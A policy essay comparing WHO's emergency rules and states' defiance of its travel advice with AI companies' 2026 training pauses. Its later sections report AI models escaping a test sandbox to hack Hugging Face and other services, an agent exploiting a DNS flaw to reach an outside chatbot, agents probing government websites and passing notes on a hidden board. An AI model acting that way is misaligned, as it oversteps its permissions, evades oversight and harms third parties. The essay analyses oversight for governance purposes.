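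WHO also had more to offer Madagascar than it had offered the DRC in 2023, because the first mpox emergency had left poorer countries with advice rather than a supply of vaccine. During the second emergency, WHO and its partners set up a scheme to share out scarce vaccine, and it kept running after the emergency ended. In its tenth round, the scheme allocated 30,000 more doses to Madagascar, which had vaccinated more than 79,000 people by June. In August 2026, Gavi and its partners launched a permanent stockpile that builds on the scheme.

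## How far states followed the recommendations

Governments decide for themselves whether to act on WHO's advice. Their domestic preparations are hard to observe, but border measures are public, so researchers have counted them. In the influenza, West African Ebola and COVID-19 emergencies, WHO advised against general travel restrictions, but many governments imposed them.

### What a state may do on its own

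Article 43 of the IHR lets a state take an additional health measure if the measure protects health at least as well as WHO's recommendations would. The measure must also pass the least-restrictive test in Article 17, which the Director-General only has to consider when making recommendations.

The government must base its decision on scientific principles, evidence of a risk to health and any specific advice from WHO. If the evidence is insufficient, the government may rely on whatever information is available.

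A government whose measures significantly interfere with international traffic must inform WHO within 48 hours and give its health reasons, unless WHO has recommended the measures. Significant interference generally means refusing people or goods entry or departure, or delaying them for more than 24 hours. WHO shares the reasons with other states and may ask the government to reconsider. In the text WHO sent out with the 2024 amendments, the government must also review the measures within three months.

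A duty to review is much weaker than an expiry date, because an entry ban continues if the government reviews and keeps it or never reviews it. Article 43 also does not clearly require a second review. WHO's non-binding recommendations therefore have a firmer time limit than the national bans that depart from them.

### Complaints without penalties

A state harmed by another state's border measure can ask for consultations, which the Director-General may now help to arrange. The information the two governments share stays confidential unless they agree otherwise.

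If a first attempt to settle a dispute over a travel ban fails, Article 56 lets the states negotiate further, ask the Director-General for help or agree to arbitration. An arbitration award would be binding, but no government is known to have sought one in such a dispute. Disputes between a state and WHO go to the World Health Assembly.

The new committee of States Parties is unlikely to put much more pressure on states to follow recommendations. Article 54 bis requires it to work in a "non-adversarial, non-punitive" way and directs it mainly towards cooperation and financing. It need only meet every two years. It must adopt its terms of reference by consensus, so a government that expects criticism of its border policy can block a stricter procedure.

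### Influenza in 2009

The H1N1 pandemic was the first test of the 2005 rules. WHO recommended against trade and travel restrictions because it did not expect them to stop the virus. *Domestic politics and the WHO's International Health Regulations* (Worsnop, 2016) found that 47 of the 193 WHO member states (24 per cent) imposed barriers anyway.

Some of these barriers had little to do with how influenza spreads. According to *Use of Revised International Health Regulations during Influenza A (H1N1) Epidemic, 2009*, some countries stopped importing American pork, although cooked pork does not transmit the virus. Others quarantined North Americans whether or not they might have caught the virus. One government defended its quarantine by saying that the United States and Mexico had failed to screen departing travellers. The US government pointed out that WHO was not advising such screening.

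The US had the better legal argument, because Article 42 requires states to apply health measures without discrimination and a person's passport is not evidence that they were exposed. Still, the exchange shows how a country that follows WHO's advice can give others a reason to ignore it.

Worsnop cites an estimate that Mexico lost $2.3 billion in trade that spring. Foreign barriers cannot account for all of it, because the world was in recession and Mexico had shut down much of its own economy for several days.

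### Ebola in West Africa

The fullest count comes from the 2013–2016 Ebola epidemic. In March and April 2015, Rhymer and Speare looked up the entry rules of all 196 States Parties for *Countries’ response to WHO’s travel recommendations during the 2013–2016 Ebola outbreak* (2016). They searched government websites first, then travel and news sites, and emailed embassies when information was missing or contradictory. They obtained usable data for 187 states.

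| Treatment of foreigners arriving from countries with widespread Ebola | States | Share of 187 |
|---|---|---|
| Entry ban | 43 | 23.0% |
| Medical certificate required | 8 | 4.3% |
| Mandatory quarantine | 6 | 3.2% |
| Ban on citizens of the affected countries only | 1 | 0.5% |
| **Total that exceeded or disregarded WHO's advice** | **58** | **31.0%** |

The figures cover a single month, about seven months after the determination, so they omit any ban a government had already lifted. For about a quarter of the states, the main source was a travel or news website, which may have been out of date.

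The total also depends on whether screening travellers on arrival counts as exceeding WHO's advice. WHO had not recommended screening, but 85 of the 144 states that admitted people from the affected countries did it. Adding those 85 to the 43 with entry bans gives at least 128 states, or 68 per cent, that did more at the border than WHO recommended. Rhymer and Speare had good reason to leave screening out of their count, because WHO tolerated it and asked the countries that tried it to share what they learned.

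Requiring medical certificates has a weaker legal basis than a ban, though it looks milder. Article 35 of the IHR forbids states to require health documents that neither the IHR nor WHO's recommendations provide for, except from people seeking residence. Article 35 is not among the rules that Article 43 lets a state override. The certificates also gave poor protection. As Rhymer and Speare point out, a test can miss the infection until the third day of symptoms, and a traveller with a clean certificate could still fall ill up to three weeks later.

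Bans were most common in the Americas (15 of 35 states) and Africa (18 of the 44 with data). In Europe, only Romania had one. Australia stopped processing visas for citizens of the affected countries. It later extended its restrictions to almost every foreigner who had recently been there, but maintained that this was not a travel ban.

*Provoking Barriers* (Worsnop, 2017) describes how such restrictions weaken the response to an outbreak by keeping out people and supplies and damaging economies that are already struggling. *Ebola*, an article on the international response, reports that flights into Liberia fell from 27 a week to six and that the restrictions delayed medical supplies and health experts. Airlines made many of these cuts themselves. Because the IHR bind states, not companies, WHO could only discourage the airlines from leaving.

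### COVID-19

When Tedros declared the COVID-19 emergency on 30 January 2020, he recommended no limits on travel or trade. The next day, the United States barred most foreigners who had recently been in China. On 3 February, Seif Al-Abri, who headed disease surveillance at Oman's health ministry, explained WHO's advice to the government committee on civil aviation. Half an hour after leaving the meeting, he learned that Oman was suspending flights to and from China (Eaton and Humphreys, 2020, *The need for a coordinated international pandemic response*).

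By 7 February WHO knew of 72 States Parties with travel restrictions, but only 23 had reported them officially. Some of the other 49 may have had measures too mild to require a report, but this is unlikely to be true of all 49, so a number of governments were probably already in breach of the 48-hour rule.

*Policy challenges in the provision of COVID-19 border screening* reports that 96 countries had some kind of border measure by 3 April. Almost every government restricted travel at some point in the pandemic. Under the bargain behind the IHR, states report outbreaks early in return for others keeping disruption to travel and trade to a minimum. The same article describes this bargain as "broken yet again".

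Canada held off on travel restrictions longer than most states. Its chief public health officer explained that the country had signed up to the IHR and that "we'll be called to account if we do anything different", according to *Canada’s response to international travel during COVID-19 pandemic*. Some provincial premiers blamed the federal government for letting the virus spread, and individual provinces imposed their own travel restrictions. In mid-March the federal government closed the border to most foreigners, and no other state is known to have called it to account. Counts of travel restrictions can miss rules like the provincial ones, because most studies look only at national measures or don't separate them from subnational ones, as *Managing borders during public health emergencies of international concern* points out.

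### Did the COVID-19 closures break the rules?

In February 2020, 16 global health lawyers argued in *The Lancet* that many of the travel restrictions violated the IHR. WHO had advised against them, they had little scientific support, milder measures were available, and most governments had not reported them. *The adoption of international travel measures* confirms that many people at the time believed travel restrictions were ineffective and unlawful. A later article, *How Did Human Rights Fare in Amendments to the International Health Regulations?*, adds that travel bans infringed freedom of movement and blocked international help, and that governments sometimes adopted them for domestic political reasons.

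The governments' case rests on the wording of Article 43, which lets a state act on the available information when the evidence is insufficient, as it was in early 2020. Like Article 17, it leaves open what level of protection is "appropriate". A government that will not accept a single imported case can argue that only closing its borders achieves that level. This argument grew stronger when New Zealand and several other island countries kept the virus almost entirely out for long periods by closing their borders and quarantining the few people they let in.

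Whether a state broke the Regulations probably depends on the measure. Failing to report an entry ban is a breach on any reading. An early ban by a country with no local transmission is hard to call unlawful, since it could delay the virus when nobody knew how dangerous it was. A ban kept in place once the virus was spreading as widely at home as abroad is much harder to defend, because it could barely change the number of infections.

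The travel restrictions on southern Africa in late 2021 soon fell into this last category. South Africa reported the Omicron variant on 24 November, and within days many governments had stopped flights from the region. By the turn of the year, Omicron was dominant in several of the countries that had stopped flights.

No arbitrator has ruled on any of this. By March 2022, Meier, Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues were arguing in *Travel restrictions and variants of concern* that global health law needs to reflect the evidence on travel restrictions. Many of them, including Burci, had also signed the 2020 article.

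### Border measures in the 2026 epidemic

Governments acted just as fast after the Bundibugyo determination on 17 May 2026. The next day, the US CDC banned entry by foreigners who had been in the DRC, Uganda or South Sudan in the previous 21 days. CDC's *Order* (2026) described the virus as confirmed only in the DRC and Uganda. An amended version four days later extended the ban to green card holders, according to CDC's *Order Suspending the Right to Introduce Certain Persons* (2026). It is unclear whether Article 43 still bound the United States after its withdrawal from WHO.

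In late May Canada suspended visas and other immigration documents for residents of the same three countries. It also barred foreigners who had recently been in the DRC and required other travellers from the region to quarantine for 21 days. Rwanda refused entry to foreigners who had passed through the DRC in the previous 30 days, nine days more than the longest incubation period. The Bahamas, Bahrain, India, Kenya and Thailand were among the countries that stepped up screening or temporarily restricted entry, according to IBTimes UK's *Rare Ebola Strain Border Panic Triggers Swift US Travel Bans* (2026).

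Uganda was a target of these bans and also imposed its own. Al Jazeera's *Ebola outbreak* (2026) reported that Uganda suspended direct flights to and from the DRC, stopped bus and boat crossings for four weeks and closed weekly markets near the border, while still letting freight and food through. Uganda had a better reason than Canada, because the virus was spreading just across a busy border. But WHO's warning that closures push people towards unmonitored crossings also matters most at a land border that people can walk across.

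On 30 May Tedros asked governments to reconsider their travel restrictions. Speaking in Bunia, the capital of Ituri, he said the restrictions could discourage countries from reporting cases openly, according to Anadolu Agency's *World Health Organisation chief warns countries against travel restrictions due to Ebola* (2026). Neither the United States nor Canada changed its policy.

In July, CDC instead extended the US restrictions to everyone who had recently been in the DRC, and American citizens had to spend 21 days elsewhere before flying home (CBS News, *U.S. citizens traveling in Congo must spend 21 days elsewhere*, 2026). The Department of Homeland Security planned to enforce this with orders that stop named people from boarding (Xinhua, *U.S. renews Ebola travel rules for citizens leaving DR Congo*, 2026). The July rule was harsher than the May order but more consistent, since an American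 returning from Ituri carries the same risk as a Congolese visitor.

Since 3 November, everyone flying to the United States, including aircrew, has had to sign a statement that they have not been in the DRC in the past 21 days. CDC's *Order* (2026), the notice explaining the rule, still describes the overall risk to the American public as low.

Part of Canada's policy is especially hard to reconcile with Article 43. The suspension covers people outside Canada who named the DRC, Uganda or South Sudan as their country of residence when they applied for a visa or permit. A Ugandan who moved to Germany a year ago can therefore lose the use of a valid visa, while a German who was in Kampala last week can enter and quarantine. A rule based on recent travel would be less restrictive and would protect Canada better.

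Alberga (2026) reported in *Canada extends Ebola travel restrictions for another 30 days* that Canada's measures left tens of thousands of people waiting for decisions on residency applications, and that aid agencies complained the quarantine made it harder to send staff to the region. The benefits are less clear. Canada had no Ebola cases by late August, but almost none of the countries that kept their borders open had any either.

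### When the governments' own deadlines arrived

Like WHO, the United States and Canada set time limits on their measures. Qatar also restricted travel from Uganda, and is in the table because it has since lifted its measures.

| Government | First term | Later decisions | Latest known position |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 30 days from 18 May | Order renewed on 21 June, 13 July and 12 August | Limits on Uganda still in place in October |
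| Canada | 90 days from late May | Extended by 30, 60 and then 90 days | Immigration measures run to 25 February 2027 |
| Qatar (limits on Uganda) | Not known | None known before the lifting | Lifted by 26 November |

In its August order, CDC (2026) said it needed 30 days to determine whether there had been "a material change to the risk of importation". That is a sensible basis for a time limit. CDC also kept to its dates, replacing the May order on the day it expired, 21 June, and the July order on the day it expired, 12 August. The August order was due to expire on 11 September, according to *CDC Notice Extending Title 42 Order* (2026), from the American Immigration Lawyers Association (AILA).

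CDC had more reason than WHO to be punctual, because people can board a plane the morning after an entry ban lapses.

Canada's extensions grew longer each time. In August the government announced another 30 days of border measures and called the policy precautionary (Public Health Agency of Canada, *Government of Canada extends temporary border measures*, 2026). In September it added 60 days (Ritchie, *Canada extends travel restrictions linked to Ebola outbreak for 60 days*, 2026). The latest extension of the immigration measures is for 90 days (Immigration, Refugees and Citizenship Canada, *Government of Canada extends temporary border measures*, 2026). It ends on 25 February 2027, the same day WHO's current recommendations expire.

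The renewals made sense for the DRC because the epidemic was growing. Confirmed cases in the DRC and Uganda rose from 134 at the end of May to more than 80 times that number by mid-November, so governments had more reason to worry than they had in May.

The restrictions fit Uganda's situation badly. By 21 July the country had gone a month without a new confirmed case, and all 836 known contacts had completed their monitoring, according to Xinhua's *Africa CDC urges U.S. to remove Ebola-related entry restriction on Uganda* (2026). Jean Kaseya of Africa CDC wrote to the US health secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., asking for the restrictions to end, according to allAfrica's *Africa CDC Urges U.S. to Lift Uganda Ebola Travel Restrictions* (2026). Uganda then declared its outbreak over. In October the United States still had limits on Uganda despite appeals from WHO and Africa CDC, according to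 Daily Monitor's *Ebola* (2026). Canada renewed its own limits in November.

The end of an outbreak seems a clear case of a material change in risk. The best defence is that Uganda still borders the DRC and infected people could cross again, but both governments already had a ban on people who had recently been in the DRC, which covers most of that risk.

Qatar lifted its limits on Uganda and resumed issuing all types of visa. According to allAfrica's *Africa CDC Welcomes Qatar's Decision to Lift Ebola-Related Travel and Visa Restrictions* (2026), Africa CDC credited Uganda's containment of the virus and "sustained engagement" by its foreign ministry. On that account, persuasion did more than any expiry date, and Qatar still took about four months to lift the limits after Uganda had contained its cases.

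The United States has meanwhile extended until 25 May 2027 the temporary rule that allows it to bar green card holders, as Hindustan Times' *US extends public health rule allowing entry restrictions on green card holders* (2026) reported. In a discouraging precedent, CDC used the same law in March 2020 for a 30-day order to turn migrants back at the land borders. It extended the order by 30 days in April, and in May it replaced the fixed term with periodic reviews. The order lasted until 11 May 2023.

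### Polio, where states did comply

States have followed some of WHO's travel advice. In June 2014, within weeks of the polio determination, Pakistan began requiring departing travellers to show proof of vaccination, as WHO had advised.

This advice was easier to follow than advice against closing borders. Travellers could still leave once they had a vaccine dose, so the government gave up little by following it. India and Saudi Arabia, among others, could also enforce it because they require proof of polio vaccination from people arriving from affected countries. A Pakistani worker going to the Gulf therefore needed the certificate regardless of WHO's advice.

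Compliance also depends on whether the advice makes sense locally. WHO gave Germany the same advice to stop unvaccinated residents from leaving, but Germany is not known to have done so.

### Why governments go further than WHO advises

Worsnop argues that trade and travel barriers give governments "political cover". Closing the border shows voters that the government is acting. If the virus arrives anyway, the government can say it tried, whereas one that followed WHO's advice looks careless. Democracies depend most on public approval, and those with weak health systems have most to fear from an outbreak they cannot control. She therefore expected weak health systems to have a greater effect on the use of barriers in democracies than elsewhere.

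She tested this on the 2009 data with separate statistical models of whether a state imposed barriers and how quickly it did so. Democracies with weak health systems were more likely to impose barriers and did so sooner. The result held after she accounted for exposure to the virus, trade ties, the behaviour of neighbouring states and, because most of the barriers were aimed at the United States, vulnerability to American retaliation. She interprets the speed as a sign that governments act before the public demands it.

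The 2015 Ebola data only partly fit her account. Many of the states with bans were small Caribbean democracies with limited hospitals, such as Dominica, Jamaica and Saint Lucia. Almost all European democracies with strong health systems imposed no ban, but Australia and Canada did. Bans were in place in 18 per cent of high-income states, 32 per cent of lower-middle-income states and 17 per cent of the poorest. Weak health systems may make a ban more tempting, but the Australian and Canadian cases suggest that fear of a single imported patient is sometimes enough.

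Kobayashi and Heinrich (2025) doubt that voters are the main obstacle to following WHO's advice against travel bans. In *Domestic Opposition as Messengers for International Organizations*, they argue that the public might well accept the advice but seldom hears it, and that opposition parties pass it on or play it down depending on what helps them. If this is right, WHO could do more by reaching voters than by writing to health ministries. Reaching voters may not be enough, though. In 2020, Canada's government explained WHO's advice publicly and still restricted travel.

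Distrust of WHO explains at most some of the departures from its recommendations. It may well have contributed to the American measures of 2026, given the US government's complaints about WHO. It does not explain Canada's actions. Canada is still a member, gave $8 million to countries fighting the epidemic and expressed confidence in WHO's guidance in 2020 before closing its border. Oman's health official agreed with the advice but could not persuade his own government.

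Governments also face little penalty for ignoring WHO. Rhymer and Speare call the lack of clear consequences a weakness of the IHR. They quote WHO's view that peer pressure and public knowledge are the best incentives, because a state that does not comply risks "a tarnished international image". That risk shrinks when dozens of governments do the same. Confidential consultations also limit public pressure, because they keep a government's justification, or its lack of one, secret.

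The people harmed by a border closure, such as Ugandan exporters and Congolese students, mostly live and vote outside the country that imposes it. Governments that ignored WHO mostly did more than it asked, whereas an AI company that ignored a voluntary training pause would carry on with profitable work. Judging by how states responded to WHO may therefore lead us to underestimate how many companies would break a pause.

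WHO's own declarations may also provoke excessive barriers. Worsnop argues that this can happen when WHO declares an emergency without increasing the consequences of disregarding its advice, and finds support in data from the 2014 epidemic. *The Unintended Consequences of Information Provision* (Worsnop et al., 2022) reports that more states restricted their borders after WHO declared the COVID-19 emergency and again after it called the outbreak a pandemic.

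It is difficult to prove that WHO's determinations cause border closures, because WHO makes them when an outbreak gets worse, and governments would close borders then anyway. However, the first American measures in 2020 and 2026 each came a day after the determination, which at least suggests a causal link.

### Do travel bans delay reporting?

Tedros's warning in Bunia reflects an old argument that a government expecting to lose trade and visitors has a reason not to report an outbreak. Every state gains in the long run if others report early, but once an outbreak appears, each government is tempted to shut out the affected country, and none can credibly promise beforehand that it will not. Worsnop lists cases that fit this argument, including cholera in Peru in 1991, plague in India in 1994 and China's concealment of SARS.

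Late reports have several causes, and concealment may not be the main one. *The barriers and enablers of outbreak reporting in the Asia-Pacific region*, a study of field epidemiologists, found political and bureaucratic obstacles, too few staff, poor laboratories and little time. In Ituri in 2026, the delay came mostly from test kits that could not detect Bundibugyo. The DRC declared the outbreak within a day of laboratory confirmation, although it had good reason to expect travel bans.

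Bans plausibly discourage future reporting, but the effect is hard to measure because nobody can count the outbreaks that governments hide. South Africa in 2021 and Uganda in 2026 both reported promptly and faced restrictions within days. The restrictions on Uganda stayed in place after its outbreak ended, which gives other health ministers a reason not to report an unexplained cluster of deaths.

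Laxminarayan, Reif and Malani (2014), in *Incentives for Reporting Disease Outbreaks*, point out that reporting an outbreak can also bring medical help, including vaccines, which gives a government a reason to report. WHO cannot stop other states from closing their borders, but it can try to make sure that help arrives too. For Bundibugyo, however, it had no approved vaccine to offer.

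## Time-limited AI training pauses so far, compared with the health model

AI companies began halting training in the summer of 2026. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes Claude, each stopped or postponed some of its most advanced training twice in the second half of the year. No government ordered these halts, and the companies decided when to stop and when to resume. Only Anthropic, in its latest delay, named a time when it might extend the halt.

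### OpenAI's two weeks in the summer

In July 2026, OpenAI models escaped from a closed test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (Forlini, 2026) reports that they also hacked four other services. OpenAI then found preliminary evidence that Astra, a model it had not yet released, might reach the "Critical" level for hacking in the company's safety rules. A model at that level can find unknown security flaws and exploit them in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step.

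OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August, reports that the company paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release. Reinforcement learning is the stage of training in which a model improves by trial and error. The public learned of the pause only after it had ended.

The pause lasted two full weeks and ended by 18 August, so it must have begun by 4 August. OpenAI determined only on 7 August that Astra might be Critical, so the Hugging Face break-in probably prompted the pause more than Astra did, although OpenAI told reporters that its new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically".

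Smaller training runs, other research and work on customer products continued during the pause. But after the two weeks, OpenAI kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold, with no end date, until it had more evidence that its models behaved as intended. Many Astra workloads also had to wait until engineers had moved them to more secure systems.

OpenAI did not say in its announcement who ordered the pause. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, the company's internal safety rules, a Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards, the company's leadership approves or rejects the recommendations, and a committee of the board oversees the decisions. This resembles the IHR, where experts advise and the Director-General decides. But the advisers are OpenAI leaders, and the company bears the financial cost of a pause, whereas a Director-General makes no money by ending an emergency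 too early.

OpenAI acted on a preliminary finding and confirmed 25 days later, on 1 September, in *Path to Astra*, that the model was Critical. Waiting for confirmation would have delayed action by several weeks, as it would have for the Ebola determination of May 2026.

It is less clear what ended the pause. OpenAI spent the time extending its monitoring and attacking its own research systems to find weaknesses, and it decided for itself when it had done enough. The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* reports that the security company CrowdStrike helped review the break-in, and that two AI safety organisations, METR and Redwood Research, assessed the models' behaviour. These groups were investigating the incident, and there is no sign that anyone outside OpenAI checked which training had stopped or whether it was safe to restart.

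### OpenAI's second pause

OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October, and gave its own account in *Managing frontier AI risk* in November. 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a Japanese report on that document, describes what happened. On 20 September, an AI agent (a model that carries out tasks by itself) was doing a training exercise that involved searching for information when it found a flaw in the system that translates internet names into addresses. It used the flaw to send questions to an outside chatbot. Monitoring software detected this within 15 minutes and a person began investigating three minutes later, but staff took two and a half hours to stop the job.

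In August, OpenAI had told its teams to pause any activity behind a top-priority alert unless they could rule out a false alarm within 30 minutes. If the September alert was of that kind, the teams took about five times as long as the rule allowed. OpenAI has since built a central control that cuts off a model's output within 35 seconds of an order, but someone still has to decide to give the order.

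An Associated Press report published by KQED, *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites*, dated the decision to Friday 25 September. Hours earlier, OpenAI had disclosed that it was reviewing incidents from the summer in which its agents had gone beyond their instructions on federal government websites. In November, OpenAI instead dated the pause from Sunday 20 September and linked it to the chatbot incident. The company may have stopped some work on the Sunday and the rest on the Friday, but outsiders could not tell.

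This pause had a condition for ending but no fixed length. OpenAI said it would resume "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards", and it did so after adding blocks at two independent layers of its network. It also expected to pause again as new problems appeared. The decision to resume depended almost entirely on the company's own confidence. On 28 September, three days before the restart, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any reinforcement learning run on the most advanced models. It described full safety cases, which are complete evidence-based arguments about risk, as an aspiration. There is no sign that OpenAI published a structured safety document for its own restart.

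OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, from 16 November, introduced four outside organisations that will evaluate on site how well the company's models, safeguards and monitoring work: Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. These evaluations would help someone judge whether a restart is safe, but they started after both pauses had ended.

### Anthropic's pause and its delay

Anthropic's first pause was as hard to observe as OpenAI's. *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (Axios, 2026) reports that in mid-August Anthropic said a pause on its most capable models would be unnecessary if developers followed the safeguards in its 186-page report. About two weeks later, the company disclosed that it had paused the training of unreleased models for several weeks. *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (Nolan, 2026) traces the pause to two incidents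 reported in late July. In one, Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions during a security test by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body. Anthropic's two statements do not strictly conflict, but the pause had probably begun before the first one, and readers in mid-August could not have known about it.

The second halt is still running. On 30 November Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had delayed pretraining its next model from November to January. Pretraining is the long first stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of text. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, quotes the reasons. Anthropic wanted time to protect the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model, which a thief could copy) and to improve its alignment (how reliably it behaves as intended).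 No incident prompted the delay.

*Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026) reports that the delay will last at least six weeks and that Amodei said he could extend it "if we are not satisfied with our safety and security progress by January". Of the four halts, this comes closest to a temporary recommendation, because training starts unless someone decides otherwise. But Amodei set no maximum length, and Anthropic reviews its own progress and has not announced how it will judge whether that progress is satisfactory.

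Anthropic also introduced a shorter, automatic wait of 14 days before it uses a new model to improve later ones, according to Gangwar (2026) in *Anthropic has delayed its next Claude model by at least six weeks*. A fixed wait is easy to understand and cannot drag on, but two weeks may be too short to find a problem that takes months to appear.

### Proposals for wider pauses

The best-known proposal predates all of these halts. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with large-scale risks, published an open letter asking all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, for at least six months. The pause was to be public and verifiable, and governments were to impose a moratorium if companies did not agree to it quickly. The letter set a minimum length for the pause but no rule for renewing it, and no leading developer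 paused.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher who had long warned about AI, objected in TIME that the open letter calling for a six-month pause asked for too little. He wanted an indefinite worldwide halt, because he thought a mistake with superhuman AI would leave nobody alive to learn from it. If he is right, an automatic expiry date is dangerous, since one lapse at the wrong moment could be fatal, whereas WHO can correct a lapse of a few days in its Ebola advice.

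Later proposals mostly replaced the end date with a condition. In 2025, researchers including Otto Barten of the Existential Risk Observatory, a Dutch non-profit, proposed a conditional AI safety treaty. It would require audits for training above a certain amount of computing power, and a network of national AI safety institutes could pause development if the risks were unacceptable. Another 2025 proposal, drafted by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in California, would have a coalition led by the United States and China limit the scale of training until development could continue without catastrophic risk.

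In July 2026, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed "Pacing the Frontier", which Fortune (2026) described as a request for the US government to help build tools to slow AI development if that became necessary. The signatories did not ask for an immediate pause, so the statement specifies no duration. OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed it, and in November Anthropic urged the federal government to adopt training pauses. In September OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told staff about the idea of a voluntary pause coordinated with rivals, according to *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (Siddiqui, 2026). Siddiqui expected agreement to be difficult.

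OpenAI has since favoured thresholds. Developers would have to show that they had adequate safeguards before going past each agreed level of ability, according to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026). OpenAI did not settle what the first threshold would be or how developers would pass it. It has also backed four California bills, on independent safety assessments, standards for AI auditors, the protection of young people, and biological threats. As the company describes them, none would pause training.

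| Halt or proposal | End date | Renewal rule |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, summer 2026 | Two weeks, disclosed afterwards | None |
| OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | None; the company wanted more evidence first | None |
| OpenAI, 20 September to 1 October 2026 | None; the company had to be confident in new safeguards | None |
| Anthropic, summer 2026 | None announced; it lasted several weeks | None announced |
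| Anthropic's next model | January 2027 at the earliest | The company may extend the delay |
| Anthropic's wait before using a new model on later ones | 14 days | None announced |
| Open letter, 2023 | At least six months | None |
| Conditional AI safety treaty, 2025 | None; a pause would last while risks were unacceptable | Not needed |
| Machine Intelligence Research Institute draft, 2025 | None; limits would last until development was safe | Not needed |
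| OpenAI's shared thresholds, 2026 | None; developers would have to show adequate safeguards | Not needed |

Helen Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board, argued that pacing should give a company enough time to meet a safety standard, rather than impose a fixed delay. Her point is good, because six weeks has no particular connection to how long it takes to secure a model. But a condition restrains a company only if someone else can check whether it has been met. At present only Anthropic can check whether its progress is satisfactory, although anyone can check a fixed date such as January. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, told Fortune that the industry needs "predictable, verifiable pacing", not ad hoc decisions.

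Under the IHR, temporary recommendations expire on a set date, and the emergency ends when a condition is met. None of the AI halts or proposals in the table combines a date and a condition in this way, though Anthropic's delay comes close.

### What AI writers take from health emergencies

Writers on AI emergencies have drawn on public health mainly for ways to raise an alarm. In *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance*, a study for the London policy institute Chatham House, Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues (2026) compare the COVID-19 pandemic with the 2007–08 financial crisis and the 2017 WannaCry cyberattack. They expect governments to agree on serious AI rules only after a crisis, and want them to prepare now. Their recommendations include preparing treaty texts for quick use, setting conditions that trigger emergency powers, and giving AI safety institutes official roles in a crisis.

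They describe the COVID-19 response as "disjointed" and treat it as a cautionary tale, but it also counts against part of their case. They conclude that responses to a crisis work best when institutions and monitoring already exist. In January 2020 the world already had WHO, the IHR, a defined trigger and a standing roster of experts. This preparation made a fast alarm possible, but it did not make states act together, and governments still closed their borders against WHO's advice.

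The legal scholar Truby writes in *The World Is Not Prepared for an AI Emergency* that the first signs of an AI emergency would probably look like an ordinary outage or security failure. Many outbreaks start similarly, with doctors seeing deaths before they know the cause. According to AllMind's summary of the article, his remedies include agreed definitions, escalation triggers, a global coordinator linked to the United Nations and shared incident reporting. The IHR contain a version of each.

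*Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2025), a report for the China-based World Internet Conference, draws on multilateral bodies in other fields and proposes a new framework for AI centred on the United Nations. This is a reasonable way to use such examples, because WHO's procedure depends on health ministries, laboratories and a treaty with almost universal membership, and AI has no equivalent of these.

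*Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk* (2025) reports that Chinese authorities are extending their four-phase emergency system (prevent, warn, respond and recover) to advanced AI. It finds that the first two phases fit well with company rules such as OpenAI's Preparedness Framework. For a training pause, a national system has a clear advantage over the IHR because a government can order a company within its territory to stop.

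No one has the Director-General's role for AI internationally. *The need for crisis preparedness as an arm of AI governance* asks who decides that an AI incident has become an international emergency, and so far there is no answer. None of these writers makes an expiry date a main recommendation, although it may be the part of the IHR most useful for a pause.

### Where the comparison holds

Both kinds of decision rest on uncertain evidence. WHO had eight confirmed Ebola cases when Tedros declared an emergency in May, and OpenAI had preliminary tests when it decided that Astra might be Critical. Later evidence supported both judgements, but acting early is not always right, as the H1N1 vaccine contracts of 2009 showed.

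Waiting to act and stopping activity both have drawbacks, in health and in AI. A virus spreads while a committee deliberates, and an agent with internet access can do a lot in two and a half hours. Countries lose trade and visitors after a declaration. OpenAI reported "great cost and delays to frontier research" from its new security standards, and estimated that monitoring alone adds roughly 20 per cent to the computing power needed for the monitored work.

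The decision-maker also depends on information from the party with the most to lose. Wilkinson and colleagues point out that private companies hold most of the data on what AI systems can do and how they fail. In late September, OpenAI disclosed incidents from the summer, a delay far longer than the IHR's 24-hour rule would allow if it applied to AI.

The reporting party also does not always know that there is a problem. The virus had circulated in Ituri for weeks before anyone identified it, and OpenAI's agents left one another notes on a hidden message board for months before the Hugging Face break-in. A duty to report would not have revealed either problem sooner, because nobody had noticed it.

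### Where it breaks down

Doctors, relatives and journalists can see the sick people in an outbreak and report them, and WHO can act on those reports even if the government is silent. An AI training run takes place inside a company's data centres. Outsiders may be able to estimate how much electricity a data centre uses, but they can't easily tell whether its computers are training a new model or answering customers' questions.

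Outsiders can sometimes detect AI misbehaviour that might justify a pause. Transluce, an organisation that evaluates AI, reported that agents apparently from OpenAI had tried and failed to hack a Department of Education website, though OpenAI had not confirmed this. Confirming that a company has paused training is harder. Researchers could count Ebola travel bans by reading government websites, but a hidden training run would leave no such public record.

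The two systems also restrain different parties. In much of its most disputed advice, WHO asks other states not to close their borders, while it mostly asks the affected country to do things it already wants to do, such as finding and treating patients. A training pause stops the developer from doing something it wants to do. If reporting a dangerous result triggers a halt, the developer has a stronger reason to hide the result than a health minister has to hide an outbreak. A country that reports an outbreak may also receive vaccines, and developers are offered nothing comparable for reporting.

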